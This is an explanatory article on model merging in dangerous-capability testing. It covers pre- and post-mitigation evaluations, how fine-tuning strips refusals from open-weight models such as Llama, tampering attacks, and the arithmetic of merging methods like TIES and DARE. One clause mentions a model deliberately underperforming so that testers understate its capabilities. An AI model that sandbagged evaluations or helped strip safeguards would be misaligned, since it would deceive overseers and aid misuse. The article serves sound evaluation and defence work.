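# Model merging in dangerous-capability testing

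## What merging is and what a test without safeguards measures

Model merging combines several neural networks into one by arithmetic on their weights, usually with no further training. It matters for dangerous-capability testing because once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can merge that model with others the developer never examined, and the result may be able to do things the published model could not.

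### Weights, fine-tuning and release

A language model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine what output it gives for an input. Developers set them in stages. Pre-training, in which the model learns from an enormous body of text, produces a base model. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the risks of general-purpose AI. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as worked mathematics problems, and costs far less. In work on merging, "base model" is used slightly more loosely to mean the starting point that several fine-tuned models share, even if it has itself had some fine-tuning. A checkpoint is one saved set of weights from any stage.

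Fine-tuning can also leave the original weights unchanged and train only a small add-on, such as a low-rank adapter (LoRA, for low-rank adaptation). For a weight matrix W, training produces two thin matrices, B and A, and the adapted model uses W + BA in place of W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 16, meaning that B and A share an inner dimension of 16, holds about 131,000, less than 1% as many. Adapters therefore take few resources to train and are easy to share. Adding BA to W produces an ordinary model of the original size.

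An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. The developer of a closed model keeps it on its own servers, where it can filter requests, watch for misuse, fix faults or withdraw the model. A developer that releases the weights loses these controls. Hosting sites can take a model down, but copies remain on private machines, and users can remove the safeguards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from the model repository Hugging Face. *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (Semafor, 2026) reports an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. A test before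 release has to account for what other people will do with the weights, because the developer cannot recall them if a later test goes badly.

### Merging

Suppose two people fine-tune copies of the same base model, one on mathematics and the other on program code. The copies still have the same architecture, so every weight in the mathematics model has a counterpart in the code model. The simplest merge averages each pair of weights, which produces a single model of the same size. If the merge works, the merged model solves mathematics problems and writes code nearly as well as the two specialists, although nobody has trained it on both. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, contrast this with an ensemble, which runs several models and pools their answers. A merged model needs only one run per question, compared with two for an ensemble of two models.

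Song and Zheng attribute the success of weight averaging to the models' shared base. Fine-tuning moves the weights only a short way, so both copies tend to stay in the same region of good settings, and the settings between them are usually good too. This isn't guaranteed for networks trained separately from random starting weights. Two such networks can compute exactly the same function with their internal units in a different order, and averaging them then blends unrelated parts. Models with different architectures don't have matching weights to average, so combining them requires composition, which means stacking, connecting or routing between their parts.

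Companies use merging in production. *Command A* (2025), a technical report from the AI company Cohere, describes how separate teams trained expert models in code, mathematics, safety and other fields, all starting from one general instruction-following model. Cohere then combined the experts by weighted averaging and chose the weights by manual search. Merging took little compute, but evaluation was a bottleneck because the company tracked some 500 metrics and had to test every candidate merge. Cohere also had advantages that an outsider lacks. When one expert damaged another's performance in the merge, the teams could change how they trained the experts, and they trained the merged model further to recover performance lost in merging.

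Outsiders have to use published models as they are, but they need very little else to merge them. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, says that merging can be done on consumer hardware, sometimes without a graphics processor, and doesn't require any of the models' training data. He estimates that merged models make up roughly 30% of the entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking on Hugging Face. He also goes a step beyond the mathematics-and-code case with the example that merging a model that can code with one that speaks Japanese can produce a model that codes in Japanese.

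### Dangerous-capability tests

A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model can substantially help someone cause severe harm, such as a biological or cyber attack. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes several common designs. The quickest design compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of a model that its developer has already judged safe. A more targeted one tests for a skill that experts regard as a bottleneck, a step that now stops most people from causing the harm. The most realistic and most expensive design simulates part of a threat from end to end, for example by giving novices a stand-in task and measuring how much more often they succeed with the model than without it.

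All of these tests rely heavily on proxy tasks, because performing the real tasks would be dangerous and often illegal. A cyber test may use a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model must find hidden information in a computer system set up for the test. A biology or chemistry test may use exam questions on related science. These tasks measure dangerous capabilities only indirectly. A good exam score does not show that a novice could carry out the practical work with the model's help, and a poor score may only mean that the test was badly built.

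The Forum's report also identifies a gap in bottleneck tests, which usually examine one model at a time. If one model is good at generating ideas but poor at implementation, and another has the opposite strengths, each may fail the test while a person using both gets past the bottleneck. The report describes people using two models side by side, but merging might put both strengths into a single set of weights.

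Refusals can hide a model's dangerous capabilities during testing. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and a model that refuses every question in a test scores zero even if it could have answered them. Someone who downloads the weights can often remove the refusals with a little fine-tuning and then use those capabilities. For this reason, some developers keep a low-refusal version of a model purely for testing.

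### Pre-mitigation and post-mitigation models

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, distinguish between post-mitigation and pre-mitigation models. A post-mitigation model has been through interventions such as refusal training, or has filters on its inputs and outputs, and is normally the version the public uses. A pre-mitigation model has no safety mitigations and refuses nothing. By their definition, it should also be at least as capable as the post-mitigation model in harmless fields, where neither version refuses. A version that answers everything but has lost some of its skill in the process doesn't meet this definition, and a low score from it would be falsely reassuring.

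Tests of the pre-mitigation model estimate how much harm someone could do with unrestricted access. Tests of the post-mitigation model show how well the safeguards hold, but they give only a lower bound on the harm because people keep finding new ways around safeguards. Both results matter for a closed model, since one with dangerous abilities and reliable refusals may still be fit for use through a controlled interface. Bowen and colleagues consider an open-weight release clearly unsafe if the pre-mitigation model has dangerous abilities, however well the released version refuses harmful requests.

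Developers often have no model from before safety training to test, although the term "pre-mitigation" suggests one. They may train a model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests at the same time, so that no checkpoint has the helpfulness without the refusals. In that case, as Bowen and colleagues point out, the developer must make a "helpful-only" model specially for the test. That model is itself modified, and how well it represents the worst case depends on how well it was made. Bowen and colleagues found developers using labels such as "low-refusal" without defining them, and they note that models Meta had described as tested "without guardrails" still refused requests. Readers of such a test need the compliance rate, the share of requests that the model answered, alongside the score.

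In tests, models with similar ability can differ in their willingness to answer unsafe requests. Bowen and colleagues gave four leading models of the time about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, mild enough that the models almost never refused them. They then rewrote 39 of the questions as open requests that a safety filter classed as unsafe. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70–75% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the unsafe requests and o1 with 10–15%. The percentages are rough because there were only 39 requests, but the difference is too large for the small sample to explain.

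Bowen and colleagues also made helpful-only versions of several of Meta's open Llama models, using low-rank adapters and a small set of examples. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 went from refusing 99% of a standard set of harmful requests to refusing none, while its accuracy on the multiple-choice chemistry questions fell from 54% to 52%. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, refusals fell from 69% to 5% and accuracy stayed at 66%. It is less clear whether the altered models gave more useful answers. The smaller model's accuracy on the open-ended questions did not rise, but the researchers put little trust in that measure because their automatic grader gave inconsistent results.

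### Willingness, latent ability and new ability

A later modification can remove a model's refusals, bring out an ability that the model already had but the test failed to show, or add an ability that it lacked. Reports of what modified models can do often don't distinguish between these effects, though they call for different responses from a tester.

When a model becomes more willing to answer, its compliance rate jumps but its scores on questions it never refused stay the same, as in the Llama results. Testing a good helpful-only model already accounts for this change.

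Latent ability is harder to see because the model tries and fails, rather than refusing, at a task it would have done under better conditions. Without any change to its weights, a model may get a word problem wrong when it has to answer at once and right when it can write out its steps. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, collects evidence that this effect is large. The evaluation group Apollo Research has observed that models that fail with a bare prompt and no tools often succeed in a better set-up. METR, another evaluator, found that set-up mattered more than model version on certain tasks for AI agents. Capability elicitation aims to close the gap between what a model does in a test and what it can do, using methods such as better prompts, software tools and some fine-tuning.

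If a model lacks the knowledge or skill for a task, no amount of elicitation will bring it out, and the ability would be new to the model. Developers can try to create such gaps by filtering a hazardous subject out of the pre-training data, since models seem to acquire most of their core knowledge in pre-training. Casper and colleagues report that some filtering efforts have greatly reduced what models know about biological risks, but at least one, on gpt-oss, was ineffective. Where filtering works, it is harder to undo than refusal training. Attackers can undo safeguards added after pre-training within several hundred steps of fine-tuning at most, while some filtered models have resisted thousands. But even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars if the attacker has suitable training data.

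Latent and new abilities are hard to tell apart in practice, because a failed test never proves that an ability is absent. *Unconstrained Model Merging for Enhanced LLM Reasoning* (2024) describes a merged model that was strong in both mathematics and code. When asked to solve mathematics problems by writing programs, it scored only a few points, because it kept reasoning in prose even when the prompt encouraged code. The model may have lacked the combined skill, or it may have had the skill but still defaulted to prose, and the score is consistent with both.

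Whether a skill is new also depends on the point of comparison. A skill that a model gains from its partner through merging is new to that model, but anyone who could download the partner already had access to it. The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds beyond what existing models and tools make possible. In this case, it would rise only if the merged model outperformed its partner or combined skills that no available model had together. The model that speaks Japanese and writes code is a harmless example of such a combination.

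Fine-tuning a missing ability into a model takes suitable data and someone to do the training. A merge reuses training that others have already done, which is why it deserves separate attention from testers, but it has received little so far. Research on attacks against tamper-resistant models has concentrated on fine-tuning, and Casper and colleagues list merging among the modifications that researchers have not yet tried. More general research on merging doesn't settle how far it can give a model a new ability. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, merged assorted public checkpoints and found that most methods brought no notable improvement over the base model. The one method that helped reliably generally gained less than 1% on average, although an average over sixteen general benchmarks could conceal a larger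 gain in a single skill.

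## Deciding whether merging belongs in the test

Merges of assorted public models have mostly gained little, so a tester with a limited budget needs a reason to spend part of it on merging. The argument for doing so runs as follows:

1. A dangerous-capability test should cover what the relevant actors could do with the model.
2. Anyone who holds the model's weights can merge it with other models.
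3. Merging needs little computing power and no training data, so even actors with few resources can do it.
4. The test should therefore cover merging, or the tester should justify leaving it out.

The conclusion allows for tests that leave out merging. How easily a developer can justify leaving it out depends mainly on how outsiders can access the model. They may be able to download its weights, steal them, fine-tune the model on the developer's servers, or only send it requests through an API (application programming interface), the usual way for software to use a closed model.

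### Matching what misuse actors can do

Developers already accept, at least in their written policies, that a test should find a model's best performance. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* says that these policies commonly include an intention to run evaluations that don't underestimate a model's full capabilities. Official guidance goes further, saying that the tester's effort should depend on who might misuse the model.

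In the European Union, that guidance is a voluntary code of practice for companies that develop general-purpose models. The European Commission publishes it in three chapters, one of which covers safety and security. Developers who don't follow the code may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk. The Act's rules for these models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission is due to begin enforcing them a year later.

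The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, whose drafting was led by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, covers elicitation in Appendix 3.2 of its safety chapter. Developers that sign the Code must use at least state-of-the-art techniques to avoid understating a model's capabilities, whether because the testers tried too little or because the model deliberately underperformed. At a minimum, they must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" relevant to the harm in question. The appendix lists suitable techniques, including fine-tuning, prompt engineering, and adapting the computing power used for each answer, the rate limits, the tools and the scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it plan and act). Merging isn't on the list, but the words "such as" introduce it, so the duty isn't limited to the techniques named. On a plain reading, if the relevant misuse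 actors can merge models, developers that have signed the Code must match that ability.

The same appendix also requires developers to test the model in the way people are expected to use it, including in the kinds of systems where people already use similar models. That requirement is mostly about scaffolding and tools, and applying it to merging would require a loose reading. The appendix's example techniques still matter in practice. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the practice of eight developers with Appendix 3.2 and repeats its list of techniques. Such a comparison gives developers little reason to try a technique that isn't on the list.

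OpenAI has stated a similar principle for open-weight releases. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) repeats the company's view that testing should cover "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model", including fine-tuning. OpenAI reasons that people who download a model can expand its original capabilities, and some may expand harmful ones. This reasoning applies equally to merging. The words "reasonable" and "feasibly" leave a developer to decide how far to go. For its own test, OpenAI simulated an attacker with technical skill, relevant data and a large computing budget, who would modify the model by reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers).

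The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025), a public draft of voluntary guidelines, advises evaluators to maximise a model's performance by adjusting prompts and scaffolding, by fine-tuning, or by "other means". When they interpret the results, they should allow for any additional effort or resources a threat actor could put in. The draft doesn't mention merging, but it covers models that someone could easily modify to perform well at dangerous tasks, as well as models that already do.

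All of this guidance leaves the tester to decide which actors are relevant. For biological and chemical risks, the U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests three profiles outside governments: an organised violent group with some funding, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise and few resources. A funded group might collect data and train a model itself. A lone actor is more likely to depend on what others have trained and published, and merging is one way to use it. Testers who simulate only a well-equipped attacker need some argument that the test also covers a poorly equipped one.

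Some merge results test the wrong model, because the partner that supplies the dangerous skill is already dangerous on its own. Suppose the model under test solves 35% of a set of programming problems, a partner trained on code solves 60%, and the merged model also solves 60%. The merge has given an attacker nothing that the partner didn't offer. Now suppose a second set of problems needs both programming and difficult mathematics, and the model under test solves 20% of them, the partner 25% and the merged model 45%. (All these figures are invented.) Nobody could have built this merged model without the weights of the model under test, so publishing those weights would give an attacker a capability that the partner lacks on its own.

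A tester can't know which of these cases applies without trying the merge and running the partner alone on the same tasks. The objection is therefore a reason to include the partner's own score in the test, which fits the U.S. AI Safety Institute's advice to measure risk against the tools that threat actors already have. If the partner alone answers nearly everything correctly, the merged model has little room to do better, and the tester needs harder tasks to find out whether the merge adds anything.

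### Who can merge the model

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can merge it, and the developer cannot prevent this. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of text models specifically to disable safeguards, and that researchers have found others fine-tuned for malicious tasks. These models show that the threat of modification is real, and each could be merged with any model that has the same base.

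Merging requires a shared base, so the partners available at release depend on how the new model was made. If it is a fine-tuned version of an open model, compatible partners may be available that day. If its developer trained it from scratch, there may be none outside the company until other people have fine-tuned it. Before release, the tester can fine-tune a copy of the model to stand in for a partner that doesn't exist yet. For this kind of uncertainty, the U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests a "margin of safety", a buffer the developer leaves between the risk it has estimated and the risk it expects the model to pose in the real world, partly because people will keep learning how to augment the model after release. The buffer should be larger when the harm is more severe or the estimate less certain.

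Thieves who take a closed model's weights can use the same merging methods as someone who downloads an open model, but they may have nothing to merge the model with. A closed model usually has its own architecture and base, so the fine-tuned models on public sites don't match it. However, if the company built its closed model on an open base, every public model from that base is a possible partner. Thieves may also get more than one checkpoint. For example, anyone who stole several of Cohere's separate experts in code, mathematics and other fields could have merged them with one another.

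People who can steal closely guarded weights may also have the money and skill to fine-tune them, in which case merging matters less as a cheap shortcut. This depends on how the theft happens, since an employee with access needs fewer resources than an outside group. The U.S. AI Safety Institute advises developers to consider the sophistication of possible thieves, the threat from insiders and the state of their own security when estimating the risk of theft. Developers can use the same assessment to decide whether a test should assume stolen weights and to identify which checkpoints a thief could reach.

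Some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model on the developer's servers. The customer sends training data, the service produces a modified model or an adapter, and the weights stay where they are. A customer with this kind of access can't average the model with a public one. Merging becomes possible only if the service lets customers combine adapters. For one weight matrix W, two adapters with strengths λ₁ and λ₂ would give

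W + λ₁B₁A₁ + λ₂B₂A₂,

where each product BA is the change that one adapter makes. The provider may have checked the training data for each adapter and found nothing wrong with either set, because neither shows what the two adapters do together. If the service runs only one adapter at a time, a fine-tuning test covers what customers can do. That test still matters, because several of the studies that Casper and colleagues cite on tampering attacked models through fine-tuning services, and it remains difficult to detect customers who disguise harmful training data.

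Customers with ordinary API access can't merge the model because they never hold its weights. They can pass work between it and another model, or train their own model on its answers. Both are worth testing, but a merge wouldn't measure either. If the provider made the model by merging, the merged model is the model under test. A model available both through an API and as a download counts as open-weight, since an attacker will choose whichever route allows more.

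Outside evaluators face the same limits as attackers unless the developer gives them more access. Appendix 3.4 of the Code (Samwald and colleagues) requires developers to give evaluation teams adequate access to the model. Where appropriate, this includes its internal activations, gradients (which show how a small change to each weight would affect the output), raw outputs and written reasoning. It also includes the version with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a helpful-only version if there is one. The list doesn't include the weights, so an evaluator who wants to test merges before an open-weight release has to ask for them, or ask the developer to make the merges and provide access to the results. The Code also requires developers to consider the security risks of giving evaluators deeper access, and the second option avoids handing over the weights.

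### What a merge costs, and whether fine-tuning covers it

The arithmetic of merging takes little compute. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-120b has 116.8 billion parameters and took 2.1 million hours of training on H100 chips, which are AI processors. Averaging it with a second model of the same shape would take one addition and one multiplication per weight, or about 234 billion operations. An ordinary computer can do billions of operations a second, so reading and writing the files would take longer than the calculation. A program can also merge one layer at a time, so the computer never has to hold the whole model in memory.

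A determined amateur could merge a very large model, but it takes more than an ordinary laptop. OpenAI published most of the weights of gpt-oss-120b compressed to about four bits each, which reduces the file to 60.8 gibibytes. Someone merging the model would normally expand the weights first, and at 16 bits each they would take up about 234 gigabytes. OpenAI designed the compressed model to run on a single 80-gigabyte chip. To run the merged model on the same chip, that person would have to compress it again, possibly with some loss of quality.

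Finding a good merge takes more work than making one. Evaluation was Cohere's bottleneck, although an attacker who cares about a single skill can skip most of what Cohere had to measure. The attacker still needs a way to recognise success. Someone who can't read Japanese will struggle to pick the best of ten merged models for writing it, and a novice in a technical field will have the same difficulty judging models in that field. Merging takes few resources, so many people can do it, but they won't necessarily find the merges that matter.

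The objection that a fine-tuning test already covers merging has some force, though merging, unlike fine-tuning, needs no training data. Merging gives new values to the same weights that fine-tuning adjusts, and an expert team with good data can probably improve a chosen skill more by training than an amateur can by averaging. If a simulated attacker as well equipped as OpenAI's fails to reach a dangerous level, a merge made on a home computer seems unlikely to succeed.

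But this reasoning holds only if the testers' data is as good as the data behind any partner model an attacker could find. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which the training data strongly affected how well a fine-tuning attack worked. They also say it is unclear how much the difficulty of obtaining data limits attackers. If it limits them a great deal, merging matters more, because it gives them the benefit of data they could never have collected. The partner's developer may have had private records, paid specialists or years of user feedback that the testers lack.

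Casper and colleagues also warn that safety measures that appear robust to some forms of tampering can fail against others, citing Che and colleagues (2025). They list the same paper among studies in which modifying a model brought out harmful behaviour and capabilities even though the model had seemed relatively safe as released. Tests that only vary the prompt would miss such effects. When Casper and colleagues wrote in March 2026, researchers had not yet studied merging, pruning (deleting some of the weights) or quantization (storing them less precisely) as attacks on tamper-resistant models. Nobody knows, then, whether a model that withstands fine-tuning would also withstand a merge.

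Few developers of open-weight models could rely on the fine-tuning objection, because most haven't published a fine-tuning test. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release. Most of the others' technical reports don't mention any tampering tests. A developer with a strong fine-tuning test, using good data for the relevant skills, has a reasonable case for leaving merging out. It can strengthen that case cheaply by checking whether its fine-tuned model outperforms every merge it tries on harmless skills, such as mathematics or code. A developer with no such test can't make this case, and a small evaluation team may find a few merges a more affordable way to start than fine-tuning.

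### Where the search can stop

If merging belongs in the test, the number of possible merges is a problem. Suppose there are 20 compatible partners and the tester tries five values of the merge coefficient for each. Merging with one partner at a time gives 100 candidates. Merging with two at a time adds another 4,750, because there are 190 pairs of partners and 25 combinations of coefficients for each pair. Testing all of them at one hour each on a single machine would take more than six months and cover only one merging method, and new partners would appear in the meantime.

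Testers shouldn't leave merging out of the test just because they can't try every merge. They can't try every prompt either, or every way of fine-tuning a model, since the learning rate, number of steps, training method and data can all vary. Casper and colleagues call exhaustive testing of tampering attacks computationally prohibitive, and say there is no general understanding yet of which attacks a tester needs to try and which are redundant. In each case, testers need a limit they can defend, and they should set it before they see the results so that they don't choose when to stop based on a disappointing or alarming score.

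Testers can set one such limit by considering who might do the merging. If the concern is a lone actor with a home computer, the tester can allow a somewhat larger budget than that person would have and try the partner models that person would likely find. This works less well for an open-weight release, because thousands of people may experiment separately and share what they learn. In its discussion of cyber risks, the U.S. AI Safety Institute acknowledges that evaluators can't reproduce this process in a limited time. It suggests that they use evidence to estimate how much performance might improve after release and include that estimate in their assessment. For merging, that could mean measuring how much the best public merges of a similar older model improved on the original, then adding a comparable allowance to the new model's score.

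In the Code, Samwald and colleagues include a principle of proportionality, under which the degree of scrutiny should match the risk, and give at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations. A merge search has to fit into that time alongside the rest of the test. It makes sense to start with the merges that need the fewest resources, test them on harmless skills, and continue only if some show gains. This follows the U.S. AI Safety Institute's general advice to start with tests that need few resources and use more precise ones where the early results are inconclusive or worrying.

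Searching for a merge isn't worthwhile when no plausible result would change the decision. If the unmitigated model already exceeds the developer's danger threshold, a higher-scoring merge adds little information. If the model is so far below the threshold that even an unusually large gain wouldn't bring it up to that level, the tester can say so and state the gain assumed. Merging is most informative when the model is close to the threshold and suitable partners are easy to find. The official lists of examples don't mention merging, but they are open-ended, so this is a poor reason to leave it out.

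The table applies these considerations to each type of access. It assumes that a merge could still change the decision.

| Type of access | Can outsiders merge the model? | What to do in the test | Good reason to leave merging out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight release | Yes, as soon as compatible partners exist | Run a limited merge search and score each partner alone | A strong fine-tuning test with good data for the same skills, plus a margin for partners that appear later |
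| Stolen weights | Only if the thief can get another checkpoint of the model or the model has an open base | Run merges with the partners a thief could reach; otherwise rely on fine-tuning | No compatible partner within a thief's reach |
| Fine-tuning or adapter access | Only if the service lets customers combine adapters | Test combinations that the service allows; otherwise test fine-tuning | The service runs one adapter at a time |
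| Ordinary API access | No | Test the model alone and alongside other models | Customers never hold the weights |

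## Merging models that share a base

Most current merging methods build on four published in 2022 and 2023: weight averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE.

A model with only four weights is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the base is (1.0, 2.0, −1.0, 0.5). Fine-tuning on mathematics turns it into (1.4, 1.9, −1.0, 0.9), and fine-tuning on code turns it into (1.2, 2.5, −1.0, 0.2). Subtracting the base from each gives the task vectors:

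- mathematics: (0.4, −0.1, 0, 0.4)
- code: (0.2, 0.5, 0, −0.3)

### Weight averaging

Developers often fine-tune a model many times with different settings, keep the best version and discard the rest. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, averaged the versions instead. For K models with weights θ₁ to θ_K, the merged weights are

θ_merged = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_K) / K.

In the example, this gives (1.3, 2.2, −1.0, 0.55). When Wortsman and colleagues averaged all 72 versions of an image classifier, the result was slightly less accurate than the best single version, because some versions were poor. A "greedy soup" was more accurate than the best version. They made it by ranking the versions by accuracy on held-out examples, going down the list, and keeping each one only if adding it to the average did not lower that accuracy.

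Those versions had all learned the same task. When models have different skills, averaging weakens each skill. Averaging K models is the same as adding 1/K of each task vector to the base, so merging two specialists keeps half of each one's changes, and merging ten keeps a tenth. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023) found in *TIES-Merging* that averaging two specialists lowered their performance by about 10%, while task arithmetic caused almost no loss.

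### Task arithmetic

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced the task vector and made its strength adjustable:

θ_merged = θ_base + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + … + λ_Kτ_K.

Here τ is a task vector and λ its merge coefficient. Ilharco and colleagues mostly used one λ for the whole sum, and chose it by testing candidates on held-out examples. With a single task vector and λ = 1, the formula returns the fine-tuned model. With two task vectors at 0.5 each, it gives the plain average:

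- first weight: 1.0 + 0.5 × (0.4 + 0.2) = 1.3
- second weight: 2.0 + 0.5 × (−0.1 + 0.5) = 2.2
- third weight: −1.0, which neither model changed
- fourth weight: 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.3) = 0.55

Task arithmetic therefore improves on averaging only when the coefficients differ from 1/K. The ratio between the models can matter a good deal. *Mixup Model Merge* (Zhou, Chang and Wu, 2025) drew the ratio between two models at random instead of fixing it. For one pair of mathematics and code models, this raised the score on a set of short programming problems by about 10 percentage points over ordinary task arithmetic.

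Published coefficients are directly comparable only if they multiply the same quantity. In the formula above, a coefficient of 0.5 multiplies the sum of two task vectors, which keeps half of each. Some papers average the two vectors first, so the same coefficient keeps only a quarter of each.

Coefficients can also be negative. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on toxic comments, subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model, and cut the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8% with little loss of fluency. They also combined task vectors by analogy to classify the sentiment of Yelp reviews without labelled Yelp data. They took a task vector for Amazon sentiment, added one for ordinary Yelp text, and subtracted one for ordinary Amazon text. The merged model did slightly better than the Amazon classifier alone, which shows that merging can improve performance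 on a task for which nobody has trained a specialist.

The main fault of task arithmetic is interference, in which the changes from one task weaken or undo the changes from another. The fourth weight in the example shows this. Mathematics training raised it by 0.4 and code training lowered it by 0.3, so the merged weight moves by only 0.05. If this weight matters to both skills, the merge has lost most of what both specialists learned there. A larger coefficient doesn't help much, because it also enlarges every change that did not cancel.

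### TIES

Yadav and colleagues identified two sources of interference. One is the cancellation just described. The other comes from small changes that have little effect on a specialist's own performance but still pull the average away from a change that matters to another specialist. They found that resetting the smallest 80% of a task vector's changes to zero left a specialist performing about as well as before. Their method, TIES (trim, elect sign and merge), has three steps:

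1. Trim: in each task vector, keep the largest changes and set the rest to zero.
2. Elect a sign: for each weight, add up the remaining changes and take the sign of the total.
3. Merge: average only the changes that have this sign, ignoring zeros, then multiply by a coefficient and add the result to the base.

The default is to keep the largest 20% of changes and use a coefficient of 1, but with only four weights, this example keeps the largest two changes from each specialist. Trimming leaves (0.4, 0, 0, 0.4) for mathematics and (0, 0.5, 0, −0.3) for code. The totals are 0.4, 0.5, 0 and 0.1, so the elected sign is positive wherever there is a change. In the first and second weights, only one specialist has a change left, and the merge keeps it in full. In the fourth, the merge keeps the 0.4 from mathematics and discards the −0.3 from code. The merged task vector is (0.4, 0.5, 0, 0.4), and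 adding it to the base gives (1.4, 2.5, −1.0, 0.9).

Ignoring the zeros prevents the dilution that affects plain averaging. If the average included them, the changes in the first two weights would be half as large. In a test on a small language model, leaving out any one of the three steps lowered the average score by between 1.4 and 1.9 points.

TIES resolves a sign conflict by keeping the changes with one sign and dropping the others. The code specialist's fourth weight is 0.2, and the merged value of 0.9 is further from it than the base's 0.5 was. If code depends on that weight, the merged model will be worse at code than one made with task arithmetic. TIES also chooses the sign by size alone, and the larger change isn't always the more useful one. Yadav and colleagues tested how much better signs would help by taking them from a model trained on all eleven tasks together. This raised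 the merged model's average score from 66.4 to 72.0, close to the jointly trained model's 73.1. But an outsider who already had the jointly trained model would have no need to merge.

The advantage of TIES over task arithmetic grew as Yadav and colleagues merged more models. With two models, both methods kept nearly all of the specialists' performance. A tester who merges a model with one partner at a time may therefore see little difference between the two methods.

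### DARE

*Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) found even more redundancy in task vectors. Its method, DARE (drop and rescale), sets each change to zero with probability p and divides the surviving changes by 1 − p. If p is 0.9, about one change in ten survives, at ten times its original size. Task arithmetic or TIES then merges the thinned task vectors. Because each vector has fewer changes left, two specialists' changes are less likely to overlap.

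With p = 0.5 in the example, surviving changes double. One random draw might keep the first two mathematics changes, giving (0.8, −0.2, 0, 0), and the second and fourth code changes, giving (0, 1.0, 0, −0.6). Task arithmetic at 0.5 then produces (1.4, 2.4, −1.0, 0.2). Another draw would give different numbers, but the average over all possible draws is the ordinary task-arithmetic result.

| Model | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
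|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| Mathematics specialist | 1.4 | 1.9 | −1.0 | 0.9 |
| Code specialist | 1.2 | 2.5 | −1.0 | 0.2 |
| Average, or task arithmetic at 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.2 | −1.0 | 0.55 |
| TIES, top two changes, coefficient 1 | 1.4 | 2.5 | −1.0 | 0.9 |
| DARE, one draw at p = 0.5, then task arithmetic at 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.4 | −1.0 | 0.2 |

The rescaling keeps the mean of each change the same, because a change δ becomes δ/(1 − p) with probability 1 − p and zero otherwise. A layer of a network adds up thousands of weighted inputs, so the random errors in the individual weights partly cancel. When Yu and colleagues dropped 90% of the changes in a mathematics model and rescaled the rest, its internal activations stayed almost the same. Without the rescaling, the activations drifted well away from the originals.

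DARE still leaves errors in individual weights. The variance of each rescaled change is δ²p/(1 − p), so at p = 0.9 the typical error in a weight is three times the change. A model can tolerate these errors only if the changes are small. Yu and colleagues found that fine-tuning usually changed weights by less than 0.002, while long further pre-training could change them by about 0.03, and DARE failed on changes that large. Larger models tolerated more dropping. A 70-billion-parameter mathematics model still worked after 99% of its changes were dropped, but the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions did not.

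DARE has done worse in later tests. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, merged eight specialists at a time. With Llama 3.1 8B, DARE lost 66% of the specialists' performance on average, compared with 22% for plain averaging. Because DARE is random, a tester who uses it should try more than one random seed and record each one.

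Yu and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning "unlocks" abilities already in the base model and doesn't introduce new ones, but their evidence doesn't establish this. If it were true, merging fine-tuned models would mostly reveal latent ability, which would matter for dangerous-capability tests. Their experiments showed that most of the weight changes from fine-tuning are redundant, and that deleting even 10% of a model's complete weights ruins it. But deleting complete weights also destroys what the base model had learned, and a small, redundant change could still carry a new skill.

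### Why merging can work

Merging two models depends on the weights between theirs also performing well, as they usually do when the models share a base. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) studied this by training two copies of an image classifier on the same data in different random orders. They measured the error of networks on the straight line between the copies' weights, θ₁ and θ₂, using weights αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂ for α from 0 to 1. The "error barrier" is the highest error on this line minus the average error of the two ends.

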